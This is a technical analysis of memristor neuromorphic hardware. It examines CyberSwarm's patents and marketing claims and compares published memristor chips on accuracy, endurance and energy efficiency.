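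On-device learning means changing the weights while the device is in use. Conventional processors can do this without memristors or spikes, as graphics chips do whenever a network learns on them. For memristors it is the hardest of the three. In the earlier training step, the three weights changed by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.004, which correspond to changes of 1, 2 and 0.4 µS on the scale used here. The smallest is less than the typical programming error of 0.5 µS that Jiao and colleagues measured, so the chip could easily move that weight in the wrong direction.

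Learning also wears memristors out. Common types usually last a million to a billion switching cycles, according to Sadoun and colleagues. At 100 full cycles a second, a memristor that lasts a million cycles would wear out in less than three hours, and one that lasts a billion in about 116 days. Small adjustments may cause less wear than full cycles, and the best laboratory devices have survived more than a trillion cycles. Still, Jiang and colleagues note that most memristor accelerators are for tasks that don't change the weights often.

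CyberSwarm also says on its page that its technology is "not limited by the constraints of digital processing". This is true in a narrow sense, because a conductance can take values between fixed digital steps, but noise and variation limit how many of those values a chip can distinguish. Elsewhere on the page, the company more realistically lists making reliable technology from imperfect components as a lesson to learn from nature. This describes the engineering problem well, but the page doesn't explain how CyberSwarm solves it.

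### Is this a layer between digital and quantum computing?

Raneti describes neuromorphic computing as a layer between traditional and quantum computing. In start-up.ro's article, he says that it isn't meant to replace digital systems and is "designed for problems that neither solves efficiently". The first claim is sensible, since a crossbar needs digital circuits around it, but the second is much harder to support.

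A quantum computer stores information in quantum states, which can combine many possibilities and interfere with one another. For a few problems, such as factoring very large numbers, it needs far fewer steps than any method known for ordinary computers. A crossbar only multiplies and adds ordinary numbers, which a digital chip can also do, usually more accurately.

The crossbar does N² multiplications in one step because it has N² memristors. This is not a quantum speed-up, nor a step towards a quantum computer. A digital chip with N² multipliers could also do them all at once, though it would be large and use a lot of power. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study for a memristor chip, says the analogue approach "trades exactness for efficiency". It may reduce energy use and delay, which could be very valuable in a drone with a small battery.

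The claim looks strongest for optimisation, which means finding a good arrangement among an enormous number of possibilities. Some companies build quantum machines for this purpose. A standard test is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If four points are linked in a square, putting opposite corners in the same group makes all four links run between the groups. With 96 points there are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> ways to divide them, far too many to try one by one.

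In December 2026, researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University reported a memristor chip that solved Max-Cut problems with 96 points at room temperature. According to GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026), the memristors represent the links between the points, and the circuit's voltages influence one another until they settle into an answer. The voltages can get stuck in an arrangement that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The chip makes escape easier by gradually changing its behaviour during the run, a process called annealing. The researchers call their version "quantum-inspired".

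Noise can be useful. *Intrinsic Annealing in a Hybrid Memristor-Magnetic Tunnel Junction Ising Machine* (2025) describes a machine that adds tiny magnetic components to a memristor grid and changes one point's group at a time. Its early changes are more random, which lets it leave a poor arrangement before it settles. In one test it reached a stable solution after about 7,000 updates.

The Hong Kong chip is a good example of hardware that might handle some problems better than either a conventional processor or today's quantum computers, but it is not partly quantum. Its most striking figure, at most one microsecond for a network of 800 points, came from a simulation of a larger circuit, which conventional computers can run. The figure also excludes the time to load a problem and read the answer. Raneti doesn't mention optimisation or any other specific problem in his statement, so this reading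 is more generous than anything he is quoted as saying.

A more literal reading is that memristors connect the two kinds of computer. Vasileiadis, Sirakoulis and Dimitrakis (2025) review proposals to use memristor grids as interfaces in combined classical and quantum systems, and to simulate quantum computers. Simulation suits memristor grids because a quantum computer's operations can be written as matrices. But each additional quantum bit doubles the length of the list of numbers to multiply. Ten quantum bits need 1,024 numbers and thirty need more than a billion, too many for a crossbar of a few hundred rows to take in one step.

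## What do CyberSwarm's patents and papers show about its devices?

The fullest public descriptions of CyberSwarm's memristors come from patent filings of 2018 and 2019. GreyB lists 15 patents and applications in seven families, each of which covers one invention. Three families deal with security and one with a humidity sensor. The other three describe AI hardware: a memory element made of IGZO, another made of germanium telluride (GeTe), and a grid of electronic synapses that each hold one weight.

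The humidity sensor fits with the chief scientist's other patents. TREA's *Viorel G. Dumitru*, a list of his patents, shows that 23 of his latest 30 US patents belong to the engineering company Honeywell, many of them for gas and humidity sensors. Such sensors often use thin films whose resistance depends on their surroundings. CyberSwarm's memory elements are also thin films, with a resistance that depends on how much they have been heated.

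### The IGZO element

IGZO conducts electricity largely because some of its oxygen atoms are missing. Each gap, called an oxygen vacancy, can release electrons that carry current, so a film with many vacancies has low resistance.

Most IGZO memory elements have the film between a bottom and a top contact. A pulse of one or two volts lines up vacancies into a conducting filament, and a pulse in the opposite direction breaks it. In *Programmable resistive memory element and a method of making the same*, Dumitru, Besleaga Stan and colleagues (2021) say this design allows only a limited number of resistance settings. They instead place both contacts side by side on the film, in the same plane, and change the film between them.

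Makers of display transistors normally bake a new IGZO film in air. The heat stops some vacancies from releasing electrons, which raises the resistance. CyberSwarm's method skips this step so that the film starts with a low resistance. A generator then applies a voltage sweep to each element, gradually raising the voltage between its contacts to a chosen limit. The current heats the film, which raises the resistance in the same way as baking. A higher limit or more sweeps raise it further.

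In one of the patent's examples, every voltage sweep stops at 4 volts. In another, the sweeps stop at various limits from 4 to 20 volts, and each limit leaves the element with a different resistance. A circuit reads that resistance by applying 0.1 volts and measuring the current. At a given resistance, heating rises with the square of the voltage, so 0.1 volts produces 1/1,600 of the heat that 4 volts does and 1/40,000 of the heat that 20 volts does. The film therefore stays cool during a reading, and its resistance doesn't change.

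The main drawback is that the heating changes the resistance in a way the patent calls "mostly irreversible", and an element is especially hard to reset after the higher voltages. The inventors therefore describe the element as a read-only type of programmable memory. A factory can write a weight into it, and the device can then read that weight repeatedly.

Setting such an element accurately takes care. If the target is 50 microsiemens (µS) and a sweep lowers the conductance to 48 µS, no later sweep can raise it again. A designer who uses two elements for each weight can compensate by also lowering the other element's conductance by 2 µS, because the weight depends only on the difference between the two.

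The same trick would allow a little learning. In the earlier crossbar example, a pair of 100 and 20 µS held a weight of 0.8. Lowering the second element to 19 µS raises the weight to 0.81, and lowering the first to 99 µS brings it back to 0.8. But each correction uses up some of the range. If the elements can't go below 1 µS and each step is 1 µS, the pair allows 19 upward corrections and 99 downward ones, while training can easily need thousands. An IGZO element of this kind could be recalibrated occasionally, but it could not keep learning for years in a robot.

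Two practical details also point to programming in the factory. The heating must be done in air, but finished chips usually have a coating or package that keeps air out, so it is unclear whether an element would respond the same way after packaging. The sweeps need up to 20 volts. Display electronics often work at such voltages, but the transistors in a modern processor run at about one volt.

Dumitru and his co-inventors describe "a great number" of resistance states but don't say how many. They also don't report how many elements they tested, how much the elements differed or how long a setting lasted. Their patent is good evidence that the effect exists, since they measured it, but a chip designer would need all of those figures before using the effect.

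CyberSwarm later received two more American patents with the same title, in November 2021 and July 2023, and another application appeared in November 2023. StorageNewsletter's *CybersWarm Assigned Patent* quotes the abstract of the July 2023 patent, which opens with the same description as the first patent's. Companies often file follow-up applications to claim more versions of one invention, and these look like examples of that practice, so they are weak evidence of a newer device.

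### The GeTe element

GeTe is a phase-change material. Its resistance is high when its atoms are disordered (the amorphous state) and low when they form crystals. According to the review article *Memristive Physical Reservoir Computing*, a long, weak electrical pulse warms such a material enough for crystals to form. A short, strong pulse melts it, and it then cools too fast for the atoms to line up again. The resistance in the two states often differs by a factor of more than a thousand.

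Two states are enough to store a one or a zero, but a neural network's weight needs many settings in between. *Multiple memory states device and method of making same* (Dumitru, Besleaga Stan and colleagues, 2022) describes the existing ways of producing these settings as either complicated to manufacture or hard to control. One method uses carefully shaped pulses, and another mixes the material with an insulator.

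CyberSwarm addresses this by starting the crystallisation before anyone uses the element. The manufacturer deposits the GeTe film in its amorphous state, then heats it to between 190 and 210 °C in argon, which doesn't react with it. This lowers the film's resistivity, a measure of how strongly a material resists current whatever its shape, from more than 10,000 ohm-centimetres to 0.006. The patent doesn't give the film's thickness, but the resistance of a square piece 100 nanometres thick would drop from more than a billion ohms to 600.

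After this treatment, voltage pulses of different heights or sweeps with different upper limits produce many intermediate settings, which a circuit again reads at 0.1 volts. The patent doesn't explain in detail why the heating helps. A likely reason is that the first crystals in an amorphous film form at random places and times, while existing crystals can grow gradually.

The inventors first suggest using the element as a "write once, read many times device", but add that a short, strong pulse may melt part of the film and raise its resistance again. This makes GeTe a better candidate for learning than IGZO, since its resistance can in principle both fall and rise.

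It may not be able to do so in small steps. Phase-change memristors usually crystallise gradually but melt fairly abruptly, so a network might be able to strengthen a connection by one per cent but not weaken it by the same amount. Designers can work around this by using two elements per weight, as with IGZO, and melting both when they run out of range. The patent describes no test that repeatedly raised and lowered an element's resistance.

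Factories solder chips to circuit boards at roughly 250 °C, which is hotter than the treatment that starts the crystallisation. Even a short time at that temperature could also shift or erase weights already stored in the chip. CyberSwarm could write the weights after soldering, but would then need a way to do so on the finished board.

### What the 2020 paper adds

The GeTe work also led to a paper, *Multilevel Memristive GeTe Devices* (Velea, Dumitru and colleagues, 2020), which describes the same heat treatment and the same two ways of setting the resistance, by sweeps and by pulses. The researchers used low voltages, below the threshold at which amorphous GeTe suddenly starts to conduct well. They propose using the devices both as memories and as synapses for neuromorphic computing.

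The paper carries more weight than the patent because it appeared in the journal *Physica Status Solidi*. However, it is not independent confirmation, because three of its five authors, Velea, Dumitru and Galca, are also inventors on the GeTe patent.

Its abstract reports "a large number of intermediate resistive states" but again gives no count, so it is unclear how precise a weight one device can hold. It also gives no figures for endurance (how many times a device can change its setting before it fails) or retention (how long it keeps a setting). Read-only use depends mainly on retention, while learning needs both.

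Velea's team also studied how current flows through the film. In the standard version of the model they use, the material's own electrons or holes carry the current at low voltages, and the current rises in proportion to the voltage. At higher voltages, the contacts inject more charge than the material can supply, and the current rises with the square of the voltage or faster. The team found three such regions in the high-resistance state, which merged towards one as the resistance fell. The shape of the current-voltage curve therefore depends on the weight that the device stores, which directly affects its use in computing.

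CyberSwarm's research partners have kept looking for memristor materials. *Memristor eficient energetic bazat pe plachete micrometrice de seleniură de staniu ortorombic* (Buruiană, Bocîrnea and colleagues, May 2024) presents an energy-efficient memristor made from tiny plates of tin selenide. Velea and Galca were also on the team. The National Institute of Materials Physics' *Machine learning accelerated discovery of chalcogenides for memristors* describes a project that uses machine learning to find promising compounds in the same broad family as GeTe, and lists Velea as the contact. This is the institute's own research, so it doesn't show which material CyberSwarm uses today, but it suggests that the people who know GeTe best don't consider the choice of material settled.

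### The synapse array

In the array application, Dumitru and colleagues describe the third invention, a network with an IGZO synapse and an IGZO transistor at every crossing of a grid. The row wire connects to the transistor's gate, the contact that switches the transistor on and off, and the column wire connects to the synapse.

To set one weight, a controller switches on the transistor in the right row and applies voltage sweeps through the right column. The transistors in the other rows stay off, so the other synapses on that column don't heat up.

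The application describes three ways to set a synapse's weight. The first is by shape, since a strip of film twice as long has twice the resistance and therefore half the weight. The factory would print the whole trained network into the film, and every device made from the same set of masks would have the same weights. This would be cheap for a million identical gadgets, but any change to the network would require new masks. The second way is to make all the synapses alike and set each one by heating. The third is to set a rough weight by shape and then fine-tune it by heating. This seems the most practical, because it could correct for manufacturing differences without long programming.

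The inventors want to build the array into the display of a phone or watch. IGZO is transparent, and display factories already make transistors from it. With contacts of indium tin oxide (ITO), a transparent conductor, the whole array would be see-through. Dumitru and colleagues argue that silicon synapses need more space than a portable device can easily provide, while the display already has a large area.

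By a rough calculation, a phone screen of 7 by 15 centimetres could hold about 4.2 million synapses if each synapse and its transistor took up a square 50 micrometres wide. With two synapses per weight, that would give about 2.1 million weights, enough for a small image recognition network but far too few for a large language model.

Transparent wires would be harder because an ITO wire 10 micrometres wide would have about 50 ohms of resistance between neighbouring synapses, assuming a good film with 10 ohms per square. In the earlier example, one ohm between neighbours was enough to spoil the results in long rows. Metal wires conduct far better but are not transparent. Displays already contain thin metal wires, so a practical version would probably use thin metal wires too and give up some transparency. The application lists both kinds of material but doesn't discuss the choice between them.

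It also doesn't explain how the array computes. The full text covers how to make and set the synapses, but not how to add up the currents in a column, represent negative weights or convert the result into numbers. The inputs are also unclear, because the row wire here only switches transistors, while in an ordinary crossbar the voltage on a row is the input signal.

The simplest solution would be inputs that are either on or off. Suppose a column has synapses of 50, 20 and 30 µS, and a circuit keeps 0.1 volts across every cell whose transistor is on. If the first and third rows are on, the column collects 5 + 3 = 8 microamperes (µA), which is the correct sum. This is a guess at what the inventors intended, but it would work with the wiring they describe.

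The application contains no measurements from a finished array. The US patent office granted the patent in August 2024, according to TREA, more than five years after CyberSwarm filed the application. The patent gives the company the right to stop others from using the claimed invention. That right may be worth something to investors even if CyberSwarm has moved on to another design.

### Why the reading voltage matters

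The most detailed measurements in CyberSwarm's patents come from the encryption scheme. Ionescu and colleagues set a memristor by sweeping the voltage to 6.5 volts, then read its resistance at different voltages. The table adds the current calculated from each reading and the current an ordinary 3,900-ohm resistor would carry.

| Reading voltage | Measured resistance | Current | Current in an ordinary resistor |
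|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 V | 3,900 ohms | 26 µA | 26 µA |
| 0.5 V | 2,200 ohms | 227 µA | 128 µA |
| 1 V | 1,300 ohms | 769 µA | 256 µA |
| 2 V | 800 ohms | 2,500 µA | 513 µA |
| 3 V | 600 ohms | 5,000 µA | 769 µA |

Raising the voltage tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 volt, raises the current thirtyfold. This nonlinearity suits the encryption scheme but is a serious problem for multiplication.

If 1 volt represents an input of 1 and 0.1 volts an input of 0.1, the larger input gives 769 µA, so the smaller one should give 77 µA. It gives 26 µA, as if the weight had shrunk to a third. Ten inputs of 0.1 through ten such memristors should add up to 769 µA, but they reach only 256 µA. A network that depends on many weak signals would produce badly wrong answers.

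A chip could try to correct the inputs in advance. Half of 769 µA flows at about 0.7 volts, so the chip could use 0.7 volts instead of 0.5 to represent an input of a half. This works if every memristor's curve has the same shape. However, Velea and colleagues found that the shape changes with the resistance setting in their GeTe devices, and a row wire sends the same voltage to memristors with many different weights. If the encryption memristors behave similarly, a correction that suits a large weight will be wrong for a small one on the same row.

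Keeping the voltage fixed and varying the pulse length, as mentioned earlier, avoids this problem. At 0.1 volts, the memristor in the table passes 26 µA, so a one-microsecond pulse delivers 26 picocoulombs of charge and a half-microsecond pulse delivers 13 picocoulombs. The shape of the curve doesn't matter because the chip uses only one point on it. A capacitor at the end of each column can collect the charge, and its final voltage gives the sum.

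Low-voltage pulses also save power, though the longer pulses take more time. The memristor uses about 2.6 microwatts at 0.1 volts and 769 at 1 volt, a 300-fold difference. The synapse array would suit this method well, since a row wire could keep its transistors on longer for larger inputs. The idea appears in neither the array application nor the encryption patent.

Fixing the voltage doesn't prevent losses in the wires. At 0.1 volts this memristor has a conductance of about 256 µS, roughly five times that of the memristors in the earlier example. In a row of 128 with one ohm of wire between neighbours, the last memristor would get about a quarter of the input voltage, compared with 70 per cent in the earlier example. A crossbar would need shorter rows or memristors with a higher resistance.

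Speed could be another difficulty. The setting pulses in the patent's examples last from half a second to two seconds. At one second each, setting a million memristors one after another would take more than eleven days. A factory could set many at once, and the pulses may be longer than necessary, since a company that makes encryption keys has little reason to look for the fastest pulse. But a second per weight would be far too slow for a chip that learns in real time.

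These numbers may not apply to CyberSwarm's current chips. Ionescu and colleagues don't name the material of their memristor. Its resistance can go down as well as up, so it can't be the IGZO element as the 2021 patent describes it. It may be the GeTe element or something else. Harold writes that CyberSwarm is "leveraging a known technology" in its present chips, which would fit several kinds of memristor. The table shows what one device did by August 2019, when the company filed the patent, and it would be unfair to use it to calculate the accuracy of a 2026 chip.

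### From fixed weights to learning

CyberSwarm deliberately left learning out of the design in its array application. Eight years later, in May 2026, it promised start-up.ro real-time learning. Learning could help a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, but it changes what the memristors have to do, and the early patents contain little that would make it possible.

CyberSwarm's website is vague about how far the company has got with self-learning devices. Under the heading "Self-learning", *Harnessing Nature's Intelligence to Revolutionize AI* states that such devices "will be more energy-efficient, versatile, and adaptable in the future". In it, CyberSwarm also promises to "assimilate algorithms directly at the hardware level", which could equally describe a chip that learns or an array with factory-set weights. The technology page mentioned earlier, however, describes learning in the present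 tense.

A March 2025 post on the company blog argues that the field needs new hardware because training neural networks takes a huge amount of energy. But an array with fixed weights saves energy only when it runs the network, because ordinary computers still do the training. To reduce the energy used for training, CyberSwarm would need memristors that can change many times.

Newer filings might describe such memristors. TREA lists an application called "Analog programmable resistive memory", published in April 2024 and again in July, and another called "Pattern recognition system and method", published in November 2024. Applications can take up to 18 months to become public, so the company may have filed them in 2022 and 2023. They show that it kept working on both the memory element and the larger system. Their titles don't show whether the weights can change in use, because an analogue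 memory can be read-only and the array with fixed weights was also designed to recognise patterns.

CyberSwarm could also offer a limited kind of learning without better memristors. A network can keep nearly all its weights fixed and change only the last layer, which turns the features it has detected into a decision. If that layer has 100 inputs and ten possible answers, it has 1,000 weights, which a small digital memory can hold and update without wearing out. A drone could learn to recognise a new landing pad this way while a million other weights stayed as the factory set them. Reservoir computing, the subject of the review that explains phase-change switching, goes further and uses a fixed physical system for everything except a simple trained output. No public document shows that CyberSwarm uses either method, but a company could accurately describe both as learning on the device.

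Learning in the memristors themselves would be a much bigger achievement, and fairly easy to demonstrate. Researchers commonly plot a device's conductance while they apply hundreds of small pulses to raise it and hundreds more to lower it. The plot shows whether the steps are small, whether they are the same size in both directions and whether the device returns to its starting conductance. CyberSwarm has prototypes in customer trials, so it has very likely made such measurements. Publishing such a plot would reveal little about how it manufactures the device.

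## What have measured memristor chips achieved?

Other groups have built memristor chips with millions of devices and run neural networks on them. CyberSwarm has not yet shown this in public, so the other groups' measurements are the best available guide to what its approach could achieve.

Engineers usually give the energy efficiency of such chips in TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. Each use of a weight counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip at 10 TOPS/W uses 0.1 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule).

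### A complete chip from 2026

In July 2026, the Korean memory maker SK hynix, the American startup TetraMem and the University of Southern California reported a memristor system-on-chip for small devices. It performs 21.3 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) at a clock speed of 100 megahertz, according to the Chinese news report *65nm做AI芯片能效远超A100！SK海力士这次玩大了* (Sina, 2026). Its theoretical peak is about 2.54 trillion operations per second, according to *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (Shilov, 2026). If both figures describe the chip at full load, it uses about 0.12 watts.

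That peak is a sixteenth of what Microsoft requires for its Copilot+ laptops. This is a harsh standard for a chip aimed at small devices, and sixteen of the chips would still use only about 2 watts in total. A more serious problem is that some networks run far below the peak because they use depthwise convolution, an operation poorly suited to crossbars.

In an ordinary convolution, a network slides small filters over an image, and each filter combines all the image's channels, such as red, green and blue. Depthwise convolution gives each channel its own filter, which saves a digital chip a lot of arithmetic but wastes space on a crossbar. A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights and needs nine rows and a column to itself. A grid with 256 rows has room for 28 such filters in 28 columns, but only 252 of the 7,168 memristors in those columns, or 3.5 per cent, hold a useful weight. The chip still has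 to convert every column's output.

The researchers' paper, published in *Advanced Intelligent Systems*, is about making this operation more efficient, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, HBM 이후 '메모리 연산' 기술 검증*. Their chip appears to be TetraMem's MX100, an earlier design made with the same 65-nanometre process, or a close relative of it. *Multi-diseases detection with memristive system on chip* (2024) describes the MX100 as having ten computing units with 256-by-256 grids, including one unit designed for depthwise convolution. The chip also has a small conventional processor and 1.5 megabytes of ordinary memory to run the program and hold the data. Older experiments often needed bulky circuit boards to operate a small number of memristors.

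Another solution is to change the network. *A Time- and Energy-Efficient CNN with Dense Connections on Memristor-Based Chips* (2025) reports simulations in which MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, used crossbars poorly and so needed more power and time. The researchers' own network keeps the inputs to each layer the same size and used less energy than two standard networks with similar performance. Compact networks like MobileNet are popular in drones and cars, so a company that sells memristor chips for these devices may have to persuade its customers to redesign their networks.

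A Chinese team built a second 2026 chip from phase-change memristors to model how the brain changes in real time (Yu, 2026, *China unveils memristor chip for real-time neural dynamics*). *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) describes what appears to be the same chip, which was tested on reconstructing the folded surface of the brain. The program bends a smooth surface into shape in many small steps, and most of the delay comes from searching for the right step size. Earlier accelerators took hundreds of milliseconds for each step. The new chip works in the millisecond range by using the slow drift in conductance that other designers try to suppress. We can infer little from this about general AI work, where a drifting weight is still an error.

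### The chips that came before

In 2017, researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Hewlett Packard Labs demonstrated a 128-by-64 memristor grid with analogue inputs, weights and outputs, with the supporting electronics on separate components. By 2019, a University of Michigan chip had its converters and a control processor on the chip itself, according to Jiang and colleagues.

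The next chips were much larger. In *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (2022), Wan, Kubendran and colleagues presented NeuRRAM, which has 48 grids of 65,536 memristors each, or 3.1 million in total. That is almost 400 times as many as in the 2017 grid. In 2023, IBM presented its HERMES chip, made of phase-change memristors, and Tsinghua University presented a chip that could learn.

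The figures in the table come from three reviews: *A review of memristor* for NeuRRAM, *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* for HERMES and *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* for the Tsinghua chip. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Chip | Task and result | Energy | Compared with |
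|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM, 2022 | 99% on MNIST, 85.7% on CIFAR-10, 84.7% on spoken commands | Twice as efficient | Earlier resistive-memory chips |
| HERMES, 2023 | Wrote captions for photographs | 9.76 TOPS/W at 63.1 TOPS | No other system |
| Tsinghua, 2023 | Learned MNIST on the chip, from 8.4% to 92.3% | 35 times less | A system with a digital accelerator |

NeuRRAM's accuracy is strong evidence because the team measured it entirely on the hardware. Many earlier groups measured a few devices and simulated the rest of the network, which tends to overstate accuracy because a simulation leaves out some of the hardware's flaws. NeuRRAM scored below the best software, which gets more than 99 per cent on CIFAR-10, but it came close to software that used the same 4-bit weights, so most of the gap comes from the network and its coarse weights rather than the memristors.

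The energy comparison is less clear. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* reports a 2.3-fold energy saving for NeuRRAM over "digital counterparts". *A review of memristor* gives a similar number but compares NeuRRAM with other memristor chips. The second comparison is more likely to be right, since the NeuRRAM team set out to improve on earlier memristor chips. If so, the number isn't evidence that NeuRRAM uses less energy than a digital chip.

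The HERMES chip has about 16 million phase-change devices. At 63.1 trillion operations a second and an efficiency of 9.76 TOPS/W, it would draw about 6.5 watts, which is reasonable for a car or a large drone but too much for a small sensor.

Since 2023, researchers have put more effort into complete systems, like the SK hynix chip, and into manufacturing. Choi, Bezugam and colleagues (2025), in *Wafer-scale fabrication of memristive passive crossbar circuits for brain-scale neuromorphic computing*, made crossbars without transistors across a whole wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips. Nanowerk's *Brain-inspired AI moves closer as researchers build high-yield memristor chips* (2025) gives their yield as 95 per cent, which is high for grids without transistors. But if one memristor in twenty fails, a 256-by-256 grid has almost 3,300 faulty ones that the network has to work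 around.

### How long IGZO devices last

None of the chips described so far uses IGZO, the material in two of CyberSwarm's patents, and the published IGZO arrays are far smaller. *Large scale integrated IGZO crossbar memristor array based artificial neural architecture* (Naqi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10 by 10 grid of memristors whose resistance could be raised and lowered at about 2 volts. In the element in CyberSwarm's 2021 patent, by contrast, resistance was very hard to lower once raised. The memristors in the grid survived 500 switching cycles and kept their settings for more than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

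*High‐Performance Synapse Arrays for Neuromorphic Computing via Floating Gate‐Engineered IGZO Synaptic Transistors* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports more detailed measurements from an 8-by-8 array of three-terminal transistors, rather than two-terminal memristors. Each transistor stores its weight as charge on a buried piece of indium tin oxide, and the charge changes how well the IGZO conducts.

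All 64 devices worked, and 32 pulses took a device from its lowest conductance to its highest, a 57-fold range, in fairly even steps. Another 32 brought it back. The range had not shrunk after 25,600 pulses, or 400 full cycles. This kind of measurement would show whether CyberSwarm's devices can learn. The downward pulses lasted 40 milliseconds each, so going from the highest conductance to the lowest took 1.3 seconds, which is slow for learning. They also needed about 15 volts, which is high for a modern chip.

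The accuracies in both papers come from simulations. Naqi and colleagues report 99.33 per cent for a conventional image network and 86.46 per cent for a spiking one. Park and colleagues report 98.31 per cent on MNIST for a simulated spiking network that included the measured variation between devices. The arrays themselves are much too small for such a task, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and the larger array has ten rows.

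*Parallel Spatial Photonic Programming of Optoelectronic IGZO RRAM* (2026) describes using an array of tiny lights to set many two-terminal IGZO devices at once. Its electrical tests covered three cycles of raising and lowering the resistance, so they don't improve on the 500 cycles from 2024. Devices made of other materials can withstand many more cycles. *A Memristor Array That Holds 32 Stable States for Brain-Like Computing* (2026) reports 100,000 for tantalum oxide, and *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes more than a million as realistic for one common type of resistive memory.

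For fixed weights, 500 cycles may be plenty. A manufacturer that updated a drone's network every month for ten years would rewrite each weight only 120 times. Learning requires far more rewrites. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a network that adjusts its weights after every image changes each weight up to 60,000 times in a single pass, more than twice the number of pulses in Park and colleagues' test. A chip can reduce the writes to each memristor by accumulating changes and writing them after every hundred images, which takes extra memory, or by spreading them over several memristors per weight, which takes extra space.

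Fixed weights depend instead on retention and on withstanding constant reading. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second reads each weight at least 946 million times a year, and none of those readings may change the weight. In Park and colleagues' array, conductance changed by 3.77 per cent on average within 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. That is about three times the correction from 0.8 to 0.81 in the earlier training example, so a device could lose what it had learned in that time. Three hours of measurements is also a weak basis for a product that has to last ten years.

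Retention figures are also hard to compare. *Toward Partitioned Reference Readout for Four-Level IGZO Memory* (2026), which deals with IGZO cells that store charge, warns against combining results from different materials and test criteria into one ranking. A cell that holds 32 levels fails after much less drift than one that only has to distinguish a one from a zero.

### Learning on the chip

The Tsinghua chip is the best evidence that memristors can learn in hardware. Its larger grid has 1,568 by 100 memristors. Each weight uses two, so the grid connects every pixel of an MNIST image to each of 100 units. *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning* explains how the chip avoids the slow routine of setting a memristor, reading it and correcting it.

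The chip calculates only the direction of each weight change, using the signs of the inputs, outputs and errors. In the earlier training example, where three weights needed increases of different sizes, the Tsinghua method would raise all three by one step without checking how far they moved. Some would move too far, but training on the next examples would bring them back down. The chip also adjusts a whole row at a time, which saves energy, and the simpler updates reduce wear.

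An accuracy of 92.3 per cent shows that the method works, but MNIST is an easy test. A single layer of weights trained in ordinary software also reaches about 92 per cent. A robot learning to handle unfamiliar objects would need a much larger network and many more updates.

Most other evidence on learning is less direct. *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators* notes that many studies of training inside the grid are simulations. *A neuromorphic processor with on-chip learning for beyond-CMOS device integration* describes a real chip, TEXEL, with learning circuits and room for memristors, but its designers measured its power use without memristors and with the learning circuits switched off.

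*Actor–critic networks with analogue memristors mimicking reward-based learning* is about networks that learn from rewards, as a robot might. Its energy figures are calculations for a proposed crossbar. However, the researchers compare the crossbar with a graphics processor under both realistic and ideal conditions, which is fairer than using only the worse of the two.

### How energy comparisons mislead

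A memristor on its own can use very little energy. *Flexible Ultralow‐Power IGZO Multimodal Synaptic Transistors for Thermally Robust Neuromorphic Vision* reports 1.6 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per event for a single IGZO synapse. At 21.3 TOPS/W, the SK hynix chip uses about 94 femtojoules for one multiplication and addition, nearly 60 times as much. The devices differ, but much of such a gap comes from the converters, wiring and control circuits that a working chip needs.

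*An Event-Driven Spiking Compute-In-Memory Macro based on SOT-MRAM* (2025) reports an efficiency of 243.6 TOPS/W for a design that uses magnetic memory. The circuits that produce the output take 72.6 per cent of the power, so leaving them out of the calculation would raise the figure to about 890 TOPS/W without any improvement to the design.

Precision can affect efficiency even more. *Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) cites a 2022 resistive-memory design that achieves 1,286.4 TOPS/W with one-bit numbers but only 21.6 TOPS/W with 8-bit ones. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes as much work as 64 one-bit multiplications, so a 60-fold drop is about what one would expect. An advertisement that quoted only the one-bit figure would be accurate but would give readers almost no idea of the design's efficiency at higher precision.

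The memristor chip's efficiency lead also depends on which processor it is compared with. In its headline, Sina puts the SK hynix chip far ahead of Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and up to 400 watts, or about 1.6 TOPS/W, which makes the memristor chip 14 times as efficient. It is between seven and eight times as efficient as the H100 from 2022, at about 2.8 TOPS/W. Both Nvidia chips are data-centre processors that can run enormous networks, so neither is the natural competitor for a chip in a camera.

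A closer rival, listed in the same references as the 2022 design, is a 22-nanometre processor for small devices that calculates beside its magnetic memory instead of inside it. It reaches 21.4 trillion floating-point operations per second per watt, which equals the SK hynix figure but with a more demanding kind of number. Its newer manufacturing process gives it an advantage, but it shows that a chip can be this efficient without computing in the memory cells.

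Memristor systems show their largest energy advantages over graphics processors on small tasks. *Mechanical Properties Analysis of Flexible Memristors for Neuromorphic Computing* lists a memristor system that used 35,500 times less energy than a graphics processor on a network of 2,708 points. A table of every possible link between those points fits into less than a megabyte. On a job this small, most of a graphics processor's thousands of arithmetic units are idle but still use power. The same review lists a system for classifying blood cells at 1.547 TOPS/W, which is no better than the A100's rated efficiency.

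### One comparison recalculated

*Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* compares a spiking language model on an FPGA, a digital chip with circuits that users can reconfigure, with another language model on Nvidia's A800 graphics processor. Neither chip uses memristors. The paper reports a 19.8-fold advantage in dynamic power, the power used for active computation. It also gives enough numbers to redo the comparison for the whole system.

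| | FPGA | A800 | FPGA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic power | 13.8 W | 274.9 W | 20 times |
| Total power | 27.4 W | 328.6 W | 12 times |
| Tokens per second | 161.8 | 74.7 | 2.2 times |
| Total energy per token | 0.17 J | 4.4 J | 26 times |

The advantage falls to 12 times when all the power is counted. But the FPGA also works faster, so its advantage in energy per token is 26 times, which is better than the published figure. Energy per token is the most useful of these measures, because it determines how much text a device can produce on one battery charge.

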